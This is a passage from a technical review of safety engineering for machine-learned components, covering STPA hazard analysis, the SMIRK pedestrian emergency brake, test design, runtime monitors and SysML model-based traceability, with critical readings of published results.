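HILLS also lacks a reliable way to connect its levels. Qi, Conmy and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words, so that "no localisation" in the lifecycle might help to explain "no action" by the robot. They acknowledge that this link is lost if experts choose different words for the same cause. Matching words can also suggest links that do not exist. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each connection, but the probabilities are illustrative and they describe its practical use as an open problem. To find out whether wrong labels were making the robot swerve,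 an engineer would still have to correct the labels, retrain the network and compare the results.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts instead from five known weaknesses of neural networks in self-driving cars. A network may fail on unfamiliar scenes, need too much computing power, be hard to explain, report physically impossible things such as a floating pedestrian, or give different answers after small changes to its input. For each weakness, the paper describes an accident and a possible attack, then rates both using the car industry's procedures for safety and security risks. For example, flickering lights might slow a network down enough to delay braking. A robustness test that measures only accuracy would miss this delay, because the network may still give the correct answer.

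The list is quick to use and includes attackers, whom analysts using basic STPA easily overlook. But an analyst who starts from the network's weaknesses will tend to find hazards that originate in the network. The five headings would not lead an analyst to the mismatch described earlier, where the detector is allowed gaps longer than the brake controller will wait.

### RL-STPA: a learned pilot, one phase at a time

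A pedestrian detector supplies information to a conventional controller, but in some systems the network is itself the controller. Engineers often train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. This produces a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings directly into actions. The policy has no separate parts for navigating, avoiding obstacles and landing, so the control structure consists of little more than one opaque controller and one vehicle.

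Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divide the mission into phases because they cannot divide the controller into parts. Their example is a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. As in standard STPA, they begin by naming losses and hazards. One hazard is flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle. They then split the mission into three phases: take-off and travel, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They train the policy on the whole mission so that it can learn behaviour that spans several phases, but they test each phase separately.

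For each phase, the analysis lists unsafe control actions of all four types. It treats "obstacle avoidance" as the command because the policy's individual outputs mean little on their own. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when no tree is there, react too late, or steer too weakly.

Standard STPA would now work backward through the control structure to find causes. Senczyszyn and colleagues run experiments instead. They change the conditions step by step, record the flights and look for patterns in the failures. The plan covers sensor noise and delay, sluggish motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind. The published results are for wind and for different groups of trees, all in the obstacle-avoidance phase, with 20 flights per setting. With a single tree in the way, the drone did as follows:

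| Wind speed | Successful flights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

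The wind clearly affects performance, since a fall from 20 successes to 11 is too large to be explained by chance. The evidence for the safety limit is much weaker. With 19 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be about 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and even with perfect scores it could be nearly 14 percent. Performance drops sharply between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, but there are no results for wind speeds in that range. It is also unclear how many of the failures in the strongest wind are due to the policy, because the requirements cap the drone's speed at 15 metres per second and it may be unable to make headway against 18.

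Anyone who turned up the wind in the simulator would have got the same success rates without STPA. But the hazard analysis led Senczyszyn and colleagues to define flying within 0.25 metres of the tree as a hazard, and so to measure it. The drone sometimes flew closer than that even in still air, where its success rate was 100 percent. A tester who counted only completed flights would have missed this. It is odd that Senczyszyn and colleagues call the drone safe in still air, since by their own definition it sometimes entered a hazardous state.

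The method ends with changes to training, after which engineers are supposed to repeat the analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a training stage of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results for a later paper, so it is not yet known whether the analysis made this drone safer, or whether training in strong wind made it worse at something else.

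### Components that change in service

A component can also become unsafe after a good analysis if somebody retrains it or uses it differently. Rismani and colleagues treat this as a class of loss scenario unique to AI, in which the safeguards don't keep up with an update, retraining or wider use. "Unique" seems too strong, since ordinary software is updated too, although engineers who update ordinary software have a better idea of which parts of the old analysis still hold.

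A component's role can change even when its parameters do not. In the sepsis project, the warning system advises a physician, who decides whether to order tests. If the hospital required physicians to follow the warnings, the system would in effect be giving them orders, and they could no longer overrule a false alarm. The system's error rate could be the same in both cases, and a robustness test would then show no difference. Analysts following PHASE therefore redraw the control structure for each way of using the component.

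Some systems adjust their own components. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) treat the software that makes these adjustments as another controller, one level above the component it adjusts, and look for unsafe commands there too. For example, the software might adjust a vehicle's brake controller so that it brakes too weakly for the road. They applied the method to three systems from the literature, which may not all contain a learned component.

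Diemert and Weber classify changes by how much engineers can establish about them in advance, and the class determines what analysts have to check. At one extreme, the change affects no safety function, as when a car dims its dashboard. A car might also choose between detectors that engineers have shown to be safe in all permitted conditions. A detector meant only for darkness needs more care, because the car must confirm that it is dark before switching. Analysts would then ask what happens if the light sensor is dirty, or if the car enters a lit tunnel just after the switch.

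The hardest case is a car that keeps training its own detector on the road. Engineers cannot list the possible versions beforehand, so Diemert and Weber require the system to assess each new version in operation before adopting it. At the design stage, analysts cannot examine versions that do not exist yet, but they can work out what could go wrong with the assessment, for instance that it might use too few night-time pictures.

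## How does a hazard become a test?

The analysis of the braking car produced constraints in plain words. For example, the controller must command braking when a pedestrian is in the lane and the car is about to run out of stopping distance. Engineers cannot run such a constraint directly as a test. Khastgir (2021), in *STPA Systems Approach to Scenario Generation*, describes the remaining work as creating test scenarios for each hazard and giving each scenario a pass criterion. For a learned component, engineers also have to decide how often it may be wrong and what data it should learn from.

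AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers these extra decisions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, engineers write an argument for why they think its results are good enough. Together these arguments form an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough for a stated use.

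*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator, and publishes the requirements, data, code and results. The operational design domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The hazards came from a conventional automotive risk workshop instead of STPA, but the later steps would be the same for either.

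Few teams can take every hazard this far. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They collected 1,159 hazards, merged them into 50 and designed safeguards for three.

### From a constraint to a number

SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement rules out both missed pedestrians and ghost braking, in which the car brakes for something else, such as a traffic cone.

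In AMLAS, engineers first assign a requirement like this to the component without mentioning machine learning, then translate it into measurable properties of the network's output. Borg and colleagues required the component to detect 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7 percent within 50 metres, and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. It also had to work regardless of the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose.

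The 93 percent figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked experimentally that it was workable for SMIRK, but a workable figure may still allow too many collisions. Hawkins and colleagues want the acceptable risk decided beforehand, based on an existing system's record, a standard or the views of the people affected.

In an invented example, a manufacturer tolerates one collision in every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the lane, and drivers brake in time in 99 encounters out of 100. The emergency brake can then fail in at most 1 percent of the encounters that drivers mishandle. If drivers come to rely on it and brake in time in only 95 encounters out of 100, the permitted failure rate drops to 0.2 percent. This calculation is valid only if the brake works as well as usual when the driver has failed, which is doubtful because darkness makes both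 more likely to fail.

The tolerable miss rate should also depend on distance. With the brakes and half-second delay of the earlier example, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 37 metres to stop. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so if it misses someone at 80 metres, it gets about 22 more images before the car can no longer stop in time, compared with one or two if it misses them at 40 metres. A sensible limit would therefore be much stricter near 40 metres than near 80, but both of SMIRK's limits allow a miss rate of about 7 percent.

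Even a well-chosen miss rate per image doesn't specify how the misses are distributed. If each image had an independent 7 percent chance of a miss, the detector would miss a person in all five images of a sequence only about once in 600,000 sequences. But a detector that missed the same 7 people out of 100 in every image would have the same average, and the car would hit those people. Borg and colleagues therefore also require that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the component miss the pedestrian no more than once.

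Developers also have to balance misses against false alarms. SMIRK's detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and its developers set the cut-off at 0.448 to meet the false-alarm limit on their development data. They had judged ghost braking nearly impossible for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

### From the number to the data

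Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevant pictures show a road from the height of the car's camera. A complete set includes people at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, moving at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. Accuracy requires the box around a person to be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that fits. For the unlit road in the earlier example, engineers would need to require pictures of people in dark clothing at each measured light level.

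Hawkins and colleagues give examples of problems with data. In one, 93.6 percent of the records used to train a model for predicting kidney failure came from male patients. In a study of eye disease, a model's measured errors fell by 30 percent when the specialists discussed each label until they agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. A tester using the majority-vote labels would have counted some of the specialists' mistakes as the model's errors.

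Choosing a balanced mix of pedestrians also takes judgement. Borg and colleagues roughly matched theirs to fatal accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women from 31 to 37.5 percent for fairness. Their scripts moved eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, directions and distances. They also sent five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road to check for ghost braking.

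They then split the data by figure. The network trained on two men and a woman, while the final verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. This is a stricter test than holding back random images, since the training images included no children. But the 208,884 verification images, from 1,848 scenarios, show only three people and two of the shapes. The simulated road is also empty apart from what the scripts put there, so the images contained few objects, such as bushes or signposts, that the network could misclassify as a person.

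### Test slices and a missed construction worker

A detector can perform well on average but poorly in some cases, so Borg and colleagues also measured its performance separately for pedestrians who were near, far, running, walking or partly hidden, and for men, women and children. Engineers who had not built the model ran these tests.

SMIRK has a second network, an anomaly detector, to reduce ghost braking. It compresses the part of the image around a detected object and tries to reconstruct it. It does this badly for things unlike its training data, so if the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK ignores the object. These are the results on the verification set:

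| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The rates in the top two rows are shares of all images, including some with no pedestrian, so they do not add up to 100 percent.)

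The detector alone makes too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solves that problem but raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. For the last row, however, their results apply a limit of 3 percent. The written requirement permits only 1 percent, so 2.3 percent would fail it.

The SMIRK paper calls children the most troublesome slice and shows that SMIRK still meets its limits for them, but the paper's counts point to a worse case. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification set. He appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in about 9 percent of them, which is over the 7 percent limit. His work clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data.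 The detector was a safeguard against one hazard, but it made the other hazard worse for one kind of person, which the overall figure of 3.2 percent does not show.

Eight of the tests of the complete simulated car also included the construction worker. They covered four scenarios, each run once as written and once with slightly altered numbers. The car braked for him every time, but eight runs are too few to reliably reveal a problem of this size.

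### Choosing which conditions to combine

Scenarios for the whole car combine many conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition. Ten conditions with four values each, such as four light levels and four kinds of clothing, give 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. There are only 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions, and each choice gives 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720 pairs.

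Combinatorial testing uses a small set of tests that includes every pair of values from different factors at least once. Ten factors with four values each give 720 pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so the set needs at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Covering all 7,680 triples takes at least 64 tests.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that requires more than two conditions. Suppose the detector fails only when a dark coat, an unlit road, rain and oncoming headlights occur together. If 30 tests cover all the pairs and are otherwise random, the chance that at least one test includes all four conditions is about 11 percent. The method also leaves out values between the chosen ones and any condition that nobody listed. These gaps matter more for a learned component than for ordinary software, because a learned component's failures may lie at scattered points. One successful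 run per combination also provides very little evidence of how often the component would fail there.

SMIRK's tests had six conditions and 2,430 combinations, which Borg and colleagues reduced to 25 scenarios with pedestrians. These scenarios cannot cover every pair of values, as they claim, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one scenario had a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16.

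The pedestrian was only 20 metres away and running, so the car could not have stopped in time. But the car in the earlier example, with its half-second delay, would have slowed to about 12 metres per second. SMIRK had commanded braking at the first opportunity, so the detector was probably not at fault. In another scenario, the car hit a pedestrian at 3 metres per second. Both runs passed because the criterion required only that SMIRK start to brake. A criterion based on impact speed would have flagged at least the faster collision for investigation.

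### Tests derived from STPA

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several of these rules. They divide the operational design domain into cells, such as a range of speeds on one type of road surface, and require tests in every cell, at the boundaries between cells and for every pair or triple of important conditions. They also require tests for each unsafe control action from an STPA. To estimate the success rate in a cell to within *ε*, with a chance *δ* of being wrong, they calculate that the number of independent tests *n* should satisfy

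$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Estimating the success rate in one cell to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 738 tests. A team can visit every cell with fairly few tests, but needs many more to measure the success rate in each one.

They applied their method to a car that swerves when a truck blocks a T-junction. In 1,880 simulations, swerving avoided 81 percent of collisions and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 km/h compared with braking alone. They also report covering 100 percent of hazards and unsafe control actions, but this counts only the ones on their own list. The simulated car always detects the truck, so the remaining collisions show the limits of the manoeuvre, and the simulations don't test a learned detector.

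The drone tests by Senczyszyn and colleagues, which caught "successful" flights passing too close to a tree, are more informative about failures in an actual learned component. Other recent work focuses on generating scenarios. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, use a tree search to choose among discrete options, then sample continuous values such as speed. They tried this on WATonoBus, an automated shuttle bus. *A system safety assurance framework human vehicle interactions* extends STPA's model of human beliefs to write scenarios for a safety driver in a prototype car. It argues that test miles count for little unless they include hazardous interactions.

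Engineers can also start from past accidents. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) uses a language model to turn US crash reports about automated cars into simulator scenarios for a particular vehicle. Crash reports describe real events that an analyst may not think of. STPA can cover accidents that have not happened yet, so it makes sense to use both.

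### When nobody knows the right answer

SMIRK's simulator records where every pedestrian is, so a program can check the detector's output. But someone has to label each image of a real street, which is slow, and the labels are sometimes wrong. Metamorphic testing avoids much of this work because the tester only needs to know how the output should change when the image changes, not the correct output for each image.

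Suppose a detector reports three people in an unlabelled photograph. If the tester flips the photograph left to right, the detector should report three people in mirrored positions. If the tester darkens it slightly, the detector should still report three. If a person is missing from the new report, at least one of the two reports is wrong, though the tester may not know which. Borg and colleagues describe a tool, DeepTest, that altered road pictures in this way and found faulty behaviour in several self-driving networks.

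The method cannot reveal a mistake that the detector makes both times, such as overlooking the person in the dark coat before and after the change. Testers also have to decide how large a change may be, because thick enough fog would hide a pedestrian from anyone. The change should also correspond to something on the road. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in *Verification of the learned model* that, for a self-driving car, robustness to image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to weather. Another tool, DeepRoad, therefore uses a generative network to produce more realistic test pictures.

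In a related technique, testers give the same picture to several networks and look for disagreements. This also needs no labels, but it misses any error that the networks share.

### Held-out data, search and proof

Of these three, only held-out data, such as SMIRK's verification set, give a failure rate. That rate is meaningful if the data resemble real use and the developers have never seen them. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers with access to the verification data may fix those particular examples instead of the general weakness.

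Searching for failures is a more efficient way to find weaknesses. A program simulates some scenarios, scores each by how close the car came to the pedestrian, and makes small changes to the worst ones. It repeats this over many rounds until it finds collisions. Researchers have used such searches to test the system that SMIRK's design is based on. One version added decision trees to describe the conditions under which failures cluster, which helps developers decide what data to collect. Because the program is designed to find bad cases, the share of its scenarios that end in a collision does not indicate how often the car would crash on the road. A search that finds no collisions may also have missed the scenarios that cause them.

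Formal proof can cover every input in a defined set, including untested ones. Engineers write the requirement as a mathematical property, and a program called a solver either proves that no input in the set violates it or returns an input that does. Researchers used solvers to check a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that the regions where it gives a particular alert contain no inconsistent alerts.

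Large networks are difficult for the solver. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the solver must consider two cases for each neuron. With *n* neurons there are up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and the solver must rule out nearly all of them without examining them individually. ACAS Xu receives a handful of numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft, while SMIRK's camera supplies about 361,000 pixels to a network with 7.5 million parameters. Borg and colleagues relied on testing for SMIRK because it was much more mature for networks of that kind. In 2026, Senczyszyn and colleagues still described the scaling problems as severe.

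Even with faster solvers, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. They can prove that a network's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof is little evidence of how the network performs in rain, which changes many pixels by much more. For now, proof is most useful for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning, and the Department of Defense presents it as a complement to physical testing.

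### Runtime assurance

If engineers cannot show through testing that a learned controller is safe enough, they can limit what it can do. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when the learned one nears a safety limit.

Take the delivery drone, which must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest tree and the drone's speed *v*. If the backup controller takes a time *τ* to respond and can then slow the drone at a rate *a*, the monitor must switch control no later than at the distance

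$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + 0.25$$

If the response takes 0.1 seconds and the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared (both invented figures), the monitor must hand control to the backup 3.25 metres from the tree when the drone is flying at 5 metres per second. At the drone's top speed of 15 metres per second, the distance is about 24 metres. The monitor has to act while the backup can still stop the drone, even if the network is flying well at that moment.

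The engineers now need strong evidence only for the distance sensor, the monitor, the switch and the backup controller. These can all be conventional parts with written specifications, and ordinary testing and proof work well on them. The learned controller still needs testing, because if it flies badly, the monitor will keep interrupting it and the drone may never deliver its parcel. In a dense forest, a handover distance of 24 metres would make flying at top speed impossible even if the learned controller flew well.

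The backup must also be safe in the conditions where it takes over. A strong tailwind lengthens the stopping distance, so a monitor designed for still air will act too late. Engineers could have the monitor also measure the wind and trigger a landing when it exceeds the speeds at which they have tested the drone. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that such safeguards work for known hazards but are less effective against behaviour that nobody anticipated. For example, a monitor that measures only the distance to trees will not stop the drone from landing on a person.

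The pedestrian brake is harder to monitor. Radar can detect that something is in the lane, but deciding whether it is a person or a drifting plastic bag takes another learned component, which also needs testing. A monitor that braked for every object would cause ghost braking. SMIRK's anomaly detector is a kind of monitor, and when it rejects an object, the system leaves the braking to the driver. This was correct for a traffic cone, but the detector also rejected the construction worker, for whom the system should have braked.

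## What does a model of the whole system add to testing?

SMIRK's developers set a limit of 1 percent in one of their requirements, then judged the results against 3 percent. This sort of mistake is easy to make when someone has to copy numbers from one document to another. With model-based systems engineering (MBSE), engineers would enter the limit once in the system model, and every test report would use that value.

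### What the model holds

The usual notation for system models is SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, which the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, first released in 2007. De Koning (2022), in *SysML Version 2*, points out that SysML is a language and not a method. It gives engineers a way to write down a design, but no procedure for arriving at one.

Gebreyohannes, Karimoddini and Homaifar divide SysML's diagrams into four groups in *Applying Model-Based Systems Engineering to the Development of a Test and Evaluation*. For the braking car, requirement diagrams would list what the car and its parts must do. Structure diagrams would show each part as a block and what passes between blocks, such as the list of pedestrians the detector sends to the brake controller. Behaviour diagrams would show the order of events, such as when the controller applies and releases the brakes.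 Parametric diagrams would hold equations, such as the one that calculates stopping distance from speed, delay and braking rate.

These diagrams are views of the same stored elements, so an engineer who changes the detector's frame rate in one diagram changes it in all of them. The links between elements also have defined meanings. For instance, a block can "satisfy" a requirement, and a test can "verify" it.

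### From a hazard to a test result

Here is one chain of links for the braking car, with an invented test:

| Element | Contents | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car comes closer to a person than its minimum safe distance | |
| Unsafe control action | The controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the lane and the car is about to run out of stopping distance | Leads to the hazard |
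| Controller requirement | The controller must command braking in that situation | Rules out the unsafe control action |
| Detector requirement | At 25 mph, in any permitted light, the detector must report a pedestrian in the lane from at least 15 metres away | Follows from the controller requirement |
| Block | Detector, network version 7 | Satisfies the detector requirement |
| Test | 300 approaches to a dummy in dark clothing, in the dimmest permitted light | Verifies the detector requirement |
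| Result | 300 reports in time, network version 7 | Records the outcome of the test |

Suppose the developers now retrain the network to detect cyclists better, producing version 8. An engineer can use the modelling tool to list everything that depends on the detector's block. The requirements that the detector satisfies all need new evidence, because the existing results are for version 7. The link to the brake controller shows that another test is needed, because version 8 may lose a pedestrian for longer than the controller waits before releasing the brakes. The bench tests of the brake hydraulics remain valid because they don't depend on the detector.

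The equations can reveal a problem before anyone drives the car. If version 8 is also a larger network that takes 0.1 seconds longer to process each image, the total delay rises from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. The distance the car needs to stop from 25 mph then rises from 14.5 to 15.6 metres. A requirement of 15 metres is no longer enough, so the car might not stop in time even if version 8 passes its detection test.

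These links save less work for a learned component than for ordinary software because they don't extend inside the network. Retraining may have changed anything in there, so the team has to repeat all of the detector's tests and saves work only on testing the rest of the car.

A missing link is more dangerous because the tool will leave out the test without warning. The two teams whose brakes release too soon could have modeled the detector's gaps and the controller's wait in SysML and still not linked them.

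Arndt and Anyanhun, in *SE for AI*, point out that systems engineers normally test a finished design against fixed requirements, whereas a learned component may go through many versions after delivery. Their example is a targeting system that has to learn to recognize new kinds of tank. They propose adding intelligence forecasts to the model and using them to generate training data and test cases for future versions. They give no results, and the quality of the tests would depend on the accuracy of the forecasts.

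### What version 2 changes

The second version of SysML is recent. OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) announced it in July 2025 after seven years of work. Engineers can now write a model as text as well as draw it. The detector requirement and its test would look roughly like this:

```
requirement detectionRange {
    doc /* Report a pedestrian in the lane from at least 15 m away. */
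    subject detector : PedestrianDetector;
    require constraint { detector.reportingRange >= 15 [m] }
}

verification darkClothingTest {
    subject detector : PedestrianDetector;
    objective { verify detectionRange; }
}
```

Engineers can store text like this in the version-control tools that programmers use for code, so if someone loosens a limit from 1 percent to 3 percent, the tool records which line changed, who changed it and when. Version 2 also has a standard programming interface, which a test program can use to read the limit from the model and, after running the trials, write the result back.

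With version 1, this last step takes a lot of improvised work to connect the tools. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, linked a version 1 model to robot software through a chain of commercial tools that they call brittle and tied to one vendor. They name this as the main limitation of their work and are moving to version 2.

Good examples of SysML v2 are still scarce. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) describes a collection of 256 files from the official pilot repository. Declarations of parts and their attributes make up nearly 39 percent of the constructs. Behaviour and requirements, which are mainly what testers need, appear less often, so testers have relatively little to copy from.

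### Carrying out STPA inside the model

Analysts use STPA to find problems like the missing link between the detector's gaps and the controller's wait, and a SysML model already contains much of what they need. The controllers and brakes are blocks, and the commands and feedback are flows between them. The analyst adds the losses, the hazards and the unsafe control actions for each command, then links them to the blocks and requirements. If a designer later gives the brake controller a new command, the tool can flag the command as unanalysed.

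OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* adds the elements needed for STPA and the older methods FMEA and FTA to SysML, so a team can link all three analyses to the same design. *DSL for STPA* describes SAHRA, a similar extension for a popular commercial modelling tool.

An analyst should still draw the control structure separately instead of using the design diagrams as they are. A wiring-level diagram shows which parts exchange data, but several controllers may share one cable, so it can be hard to tell which part controls which. The diagram may also leave out the driver and the manufacturer. The design model also includes the detector from the beginning, whereas the *STPA Handbook* suggests leaving sensors out at first.

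*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) applies STPA to a fictional system in which a language model looks up documents and answers analysts' questions. It uses SysML-style activity diagrams, which show who does what in which order. The diagram has three steps: a user enters a query, the system produces an answer, and the user acts on it. Charnetzki and Pomales marked where harm could arise and where a safeguard could stop it, and from this derived six general hazard scenarios, such as a poor answer that nobody notices.

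They then matched each scenario to tests, based on how much access the testers have. In the scenario where a poor answer goes unnoticed, testers with access only to the whole system can watch whether users catch mistakes. Testers who can examine its components can also check whether the system retrieved the right passages and whether its answer is faithful to them.

Charnetzki and Pomales made the six scenarios reusable because even experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch. They say the ready-made model makes the analysis more complete and saves time, but give no counts of hazards or hours. A ready-made list could also make an analysis less complete if a team stops after considering all six.

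### How engineers have modelled learned components

Both authors work with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE had earlier drawn up a process for the Department of Defense called SEPTAR, described in *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023). The process covers requirements, contracting, development, testing and deployment. It involves testers before the department buys anything, which matters because a contract that does not mention the training data may leave them with no right to see it.

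Under SEPTAR, the team writes three documents about each learned component. A data card describes where the data came from and how people labelled them. A model card covers the component's intended users, performance and limitations. An evaluation card records the test methods, conditions and results, and the team must update it whenever the data or the model changes. MITRE expected the process to help programmes finish on time and within budget, but in September 2023 MITRE was still looking for four or five programmes to try it on.

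Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, worked out what MBSE could contribute to SEPTAR. They added an AI planner to an existing model of an autonomous ground vehicle from the Army Research Laboratory. They marked the planner with a stereotype, a label that engineers define and can give extra properties. Here the properties can include the type of AI model, the software library it came from and the data set used to train it. An engineer could use the label to list every learned component in the vehicle.

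Much of their other advice concerns what surrounds the planner. If testers cannot look inside a learned component, they have to work with its inputs and outputs, which an interface diagram specifies. The system model can also include numerical limits on the outputs for an automated test to check. An activity diagram of retraining shows where the vehicle collects new data. Testers can also compare the training data with the operating conditions specified in the system model.

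The output limits would catch a planner that commanded an impossible speed, but they would not have caught the pedestrian detector's mistake on the unlit road, because an empty list is a valid output and usually the right one. The comparison with operating conditions depends on how somebody has described the data. The data team's report on night-time pictures was misleading, so the model would have shown that night was well covered.

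Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built a model that contains more of the training process. Their paper, *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (2019), describes a toolchain in which a block can have several interchangeable versions. The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed. Its path planner has a neural version, which works from camera images, and a conventional version, which uses the pipe's true position from the simulator. That position would not be available at sea. In simulation, the conventional version generated the training data, and the developers also used the true position to get an ideal heading to compare with the network's.

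The toolchain stores the settings of every run with its results, so that another engineer can repeat the run. It also holds the assurance case, which has about 100 elements for the underwater vehicle. A reader who doubts the claim that the planner chooses safe headings can click through to the network and test data that support it. The developers gathered the training data over a flat seabed in clear water, and they varied the layout of the pipe but not its size or colour. A reader could check the stored settings to see whether the test runs had the same restrictions. Hartsell and colleagues do not report anyone finding a fault this way.

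*Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* (Raedler, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) uses stereotypes to specify the learning task itself, so that mechanical engineers can describe it without writing code. Blocks stand for steps such as loading a file, scaling an image or training a model. In one example, a 3D printer photographs each layer it prints, a pre-trained network compares the photograph with the intended shape, and the printer stops if the two differ too much.

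In the published diagrams for the printer, one block scales both pictures to 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, while the next gives the network's input as 1,000 by 1,001. This may be only a typing error, but it shows that putting a design in a formal model doesn't automatically expose such mismatches. Someone has to write a rule that the two sizes must match. Raedler and colleagues list this kind of automatic checking as future work.

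*MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, by Awadid, Robert and Langlois, models the work of the engineers instead of the product. It describes Confiance.ai, a French research programme that breaks the development of a learned component into linked activities. An engineer can open "evaluate the trained model", then "evaluate robustness", and find the recommended tools and the order in which to use them. For example, the programme advises testing a network on altered data before attempting a mathematical proof, because proof requires more resources. The programme had tried the individual methods but not yet longer sequences of them.

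### A result that goes back into the model

The most complete chain from requirement to result comes from Baras and colleagues. Their tools turn a SysML requirement into a formula, run the robots in simulation and write a score called robustness back into the model. To see how the score works, take the delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. If *d*(*t*) is its distance from the nearest obstacle at time *t*, the robustness of a flight is

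$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 0.25$$

A positive score means the drone met the requirement throughout the flight, and shows its smallest margin. A flight that came within 0.21 metres would score −0.04. The score is more informative than a pass or a fail because a drop from one version to the next warns engineers before the drone fails the requirement.

In the demonstration, three ground robots had to reach their goals while avoiding obstacles. They scored 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999, so the model flagged the second robot. The violation was real, and the designers' calculations had missed it. But those calculations came from a conventional optimization program, so catching the faulty route is not evidence that the model can find defects in a learned component.

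Baras and colleagues do include a learned detector in another demonstration. They run it on labelled scenes, measure how far its boxes fall short of the real objects, and enlarge all later boxes by a margin that would have covered the shortfall in, say, 95 percent of cases. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees the chosen percentage only if the later scenes resemble the labelled ones, and it does little for objects the detector misses. Designers can weigh the percentage against other quantities in the model. A higher percentage keeps the robot further from obstacles, but if the margins are too large, the robot may find no way through.

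The model also reduced the amount of testing. Its equations narrowed the robot's 8,192 possible sensor combinations to 92, and only 7 were simulated. This reduction relies on the equations not having ruled out the best combination.

### Measured and claimed benefits

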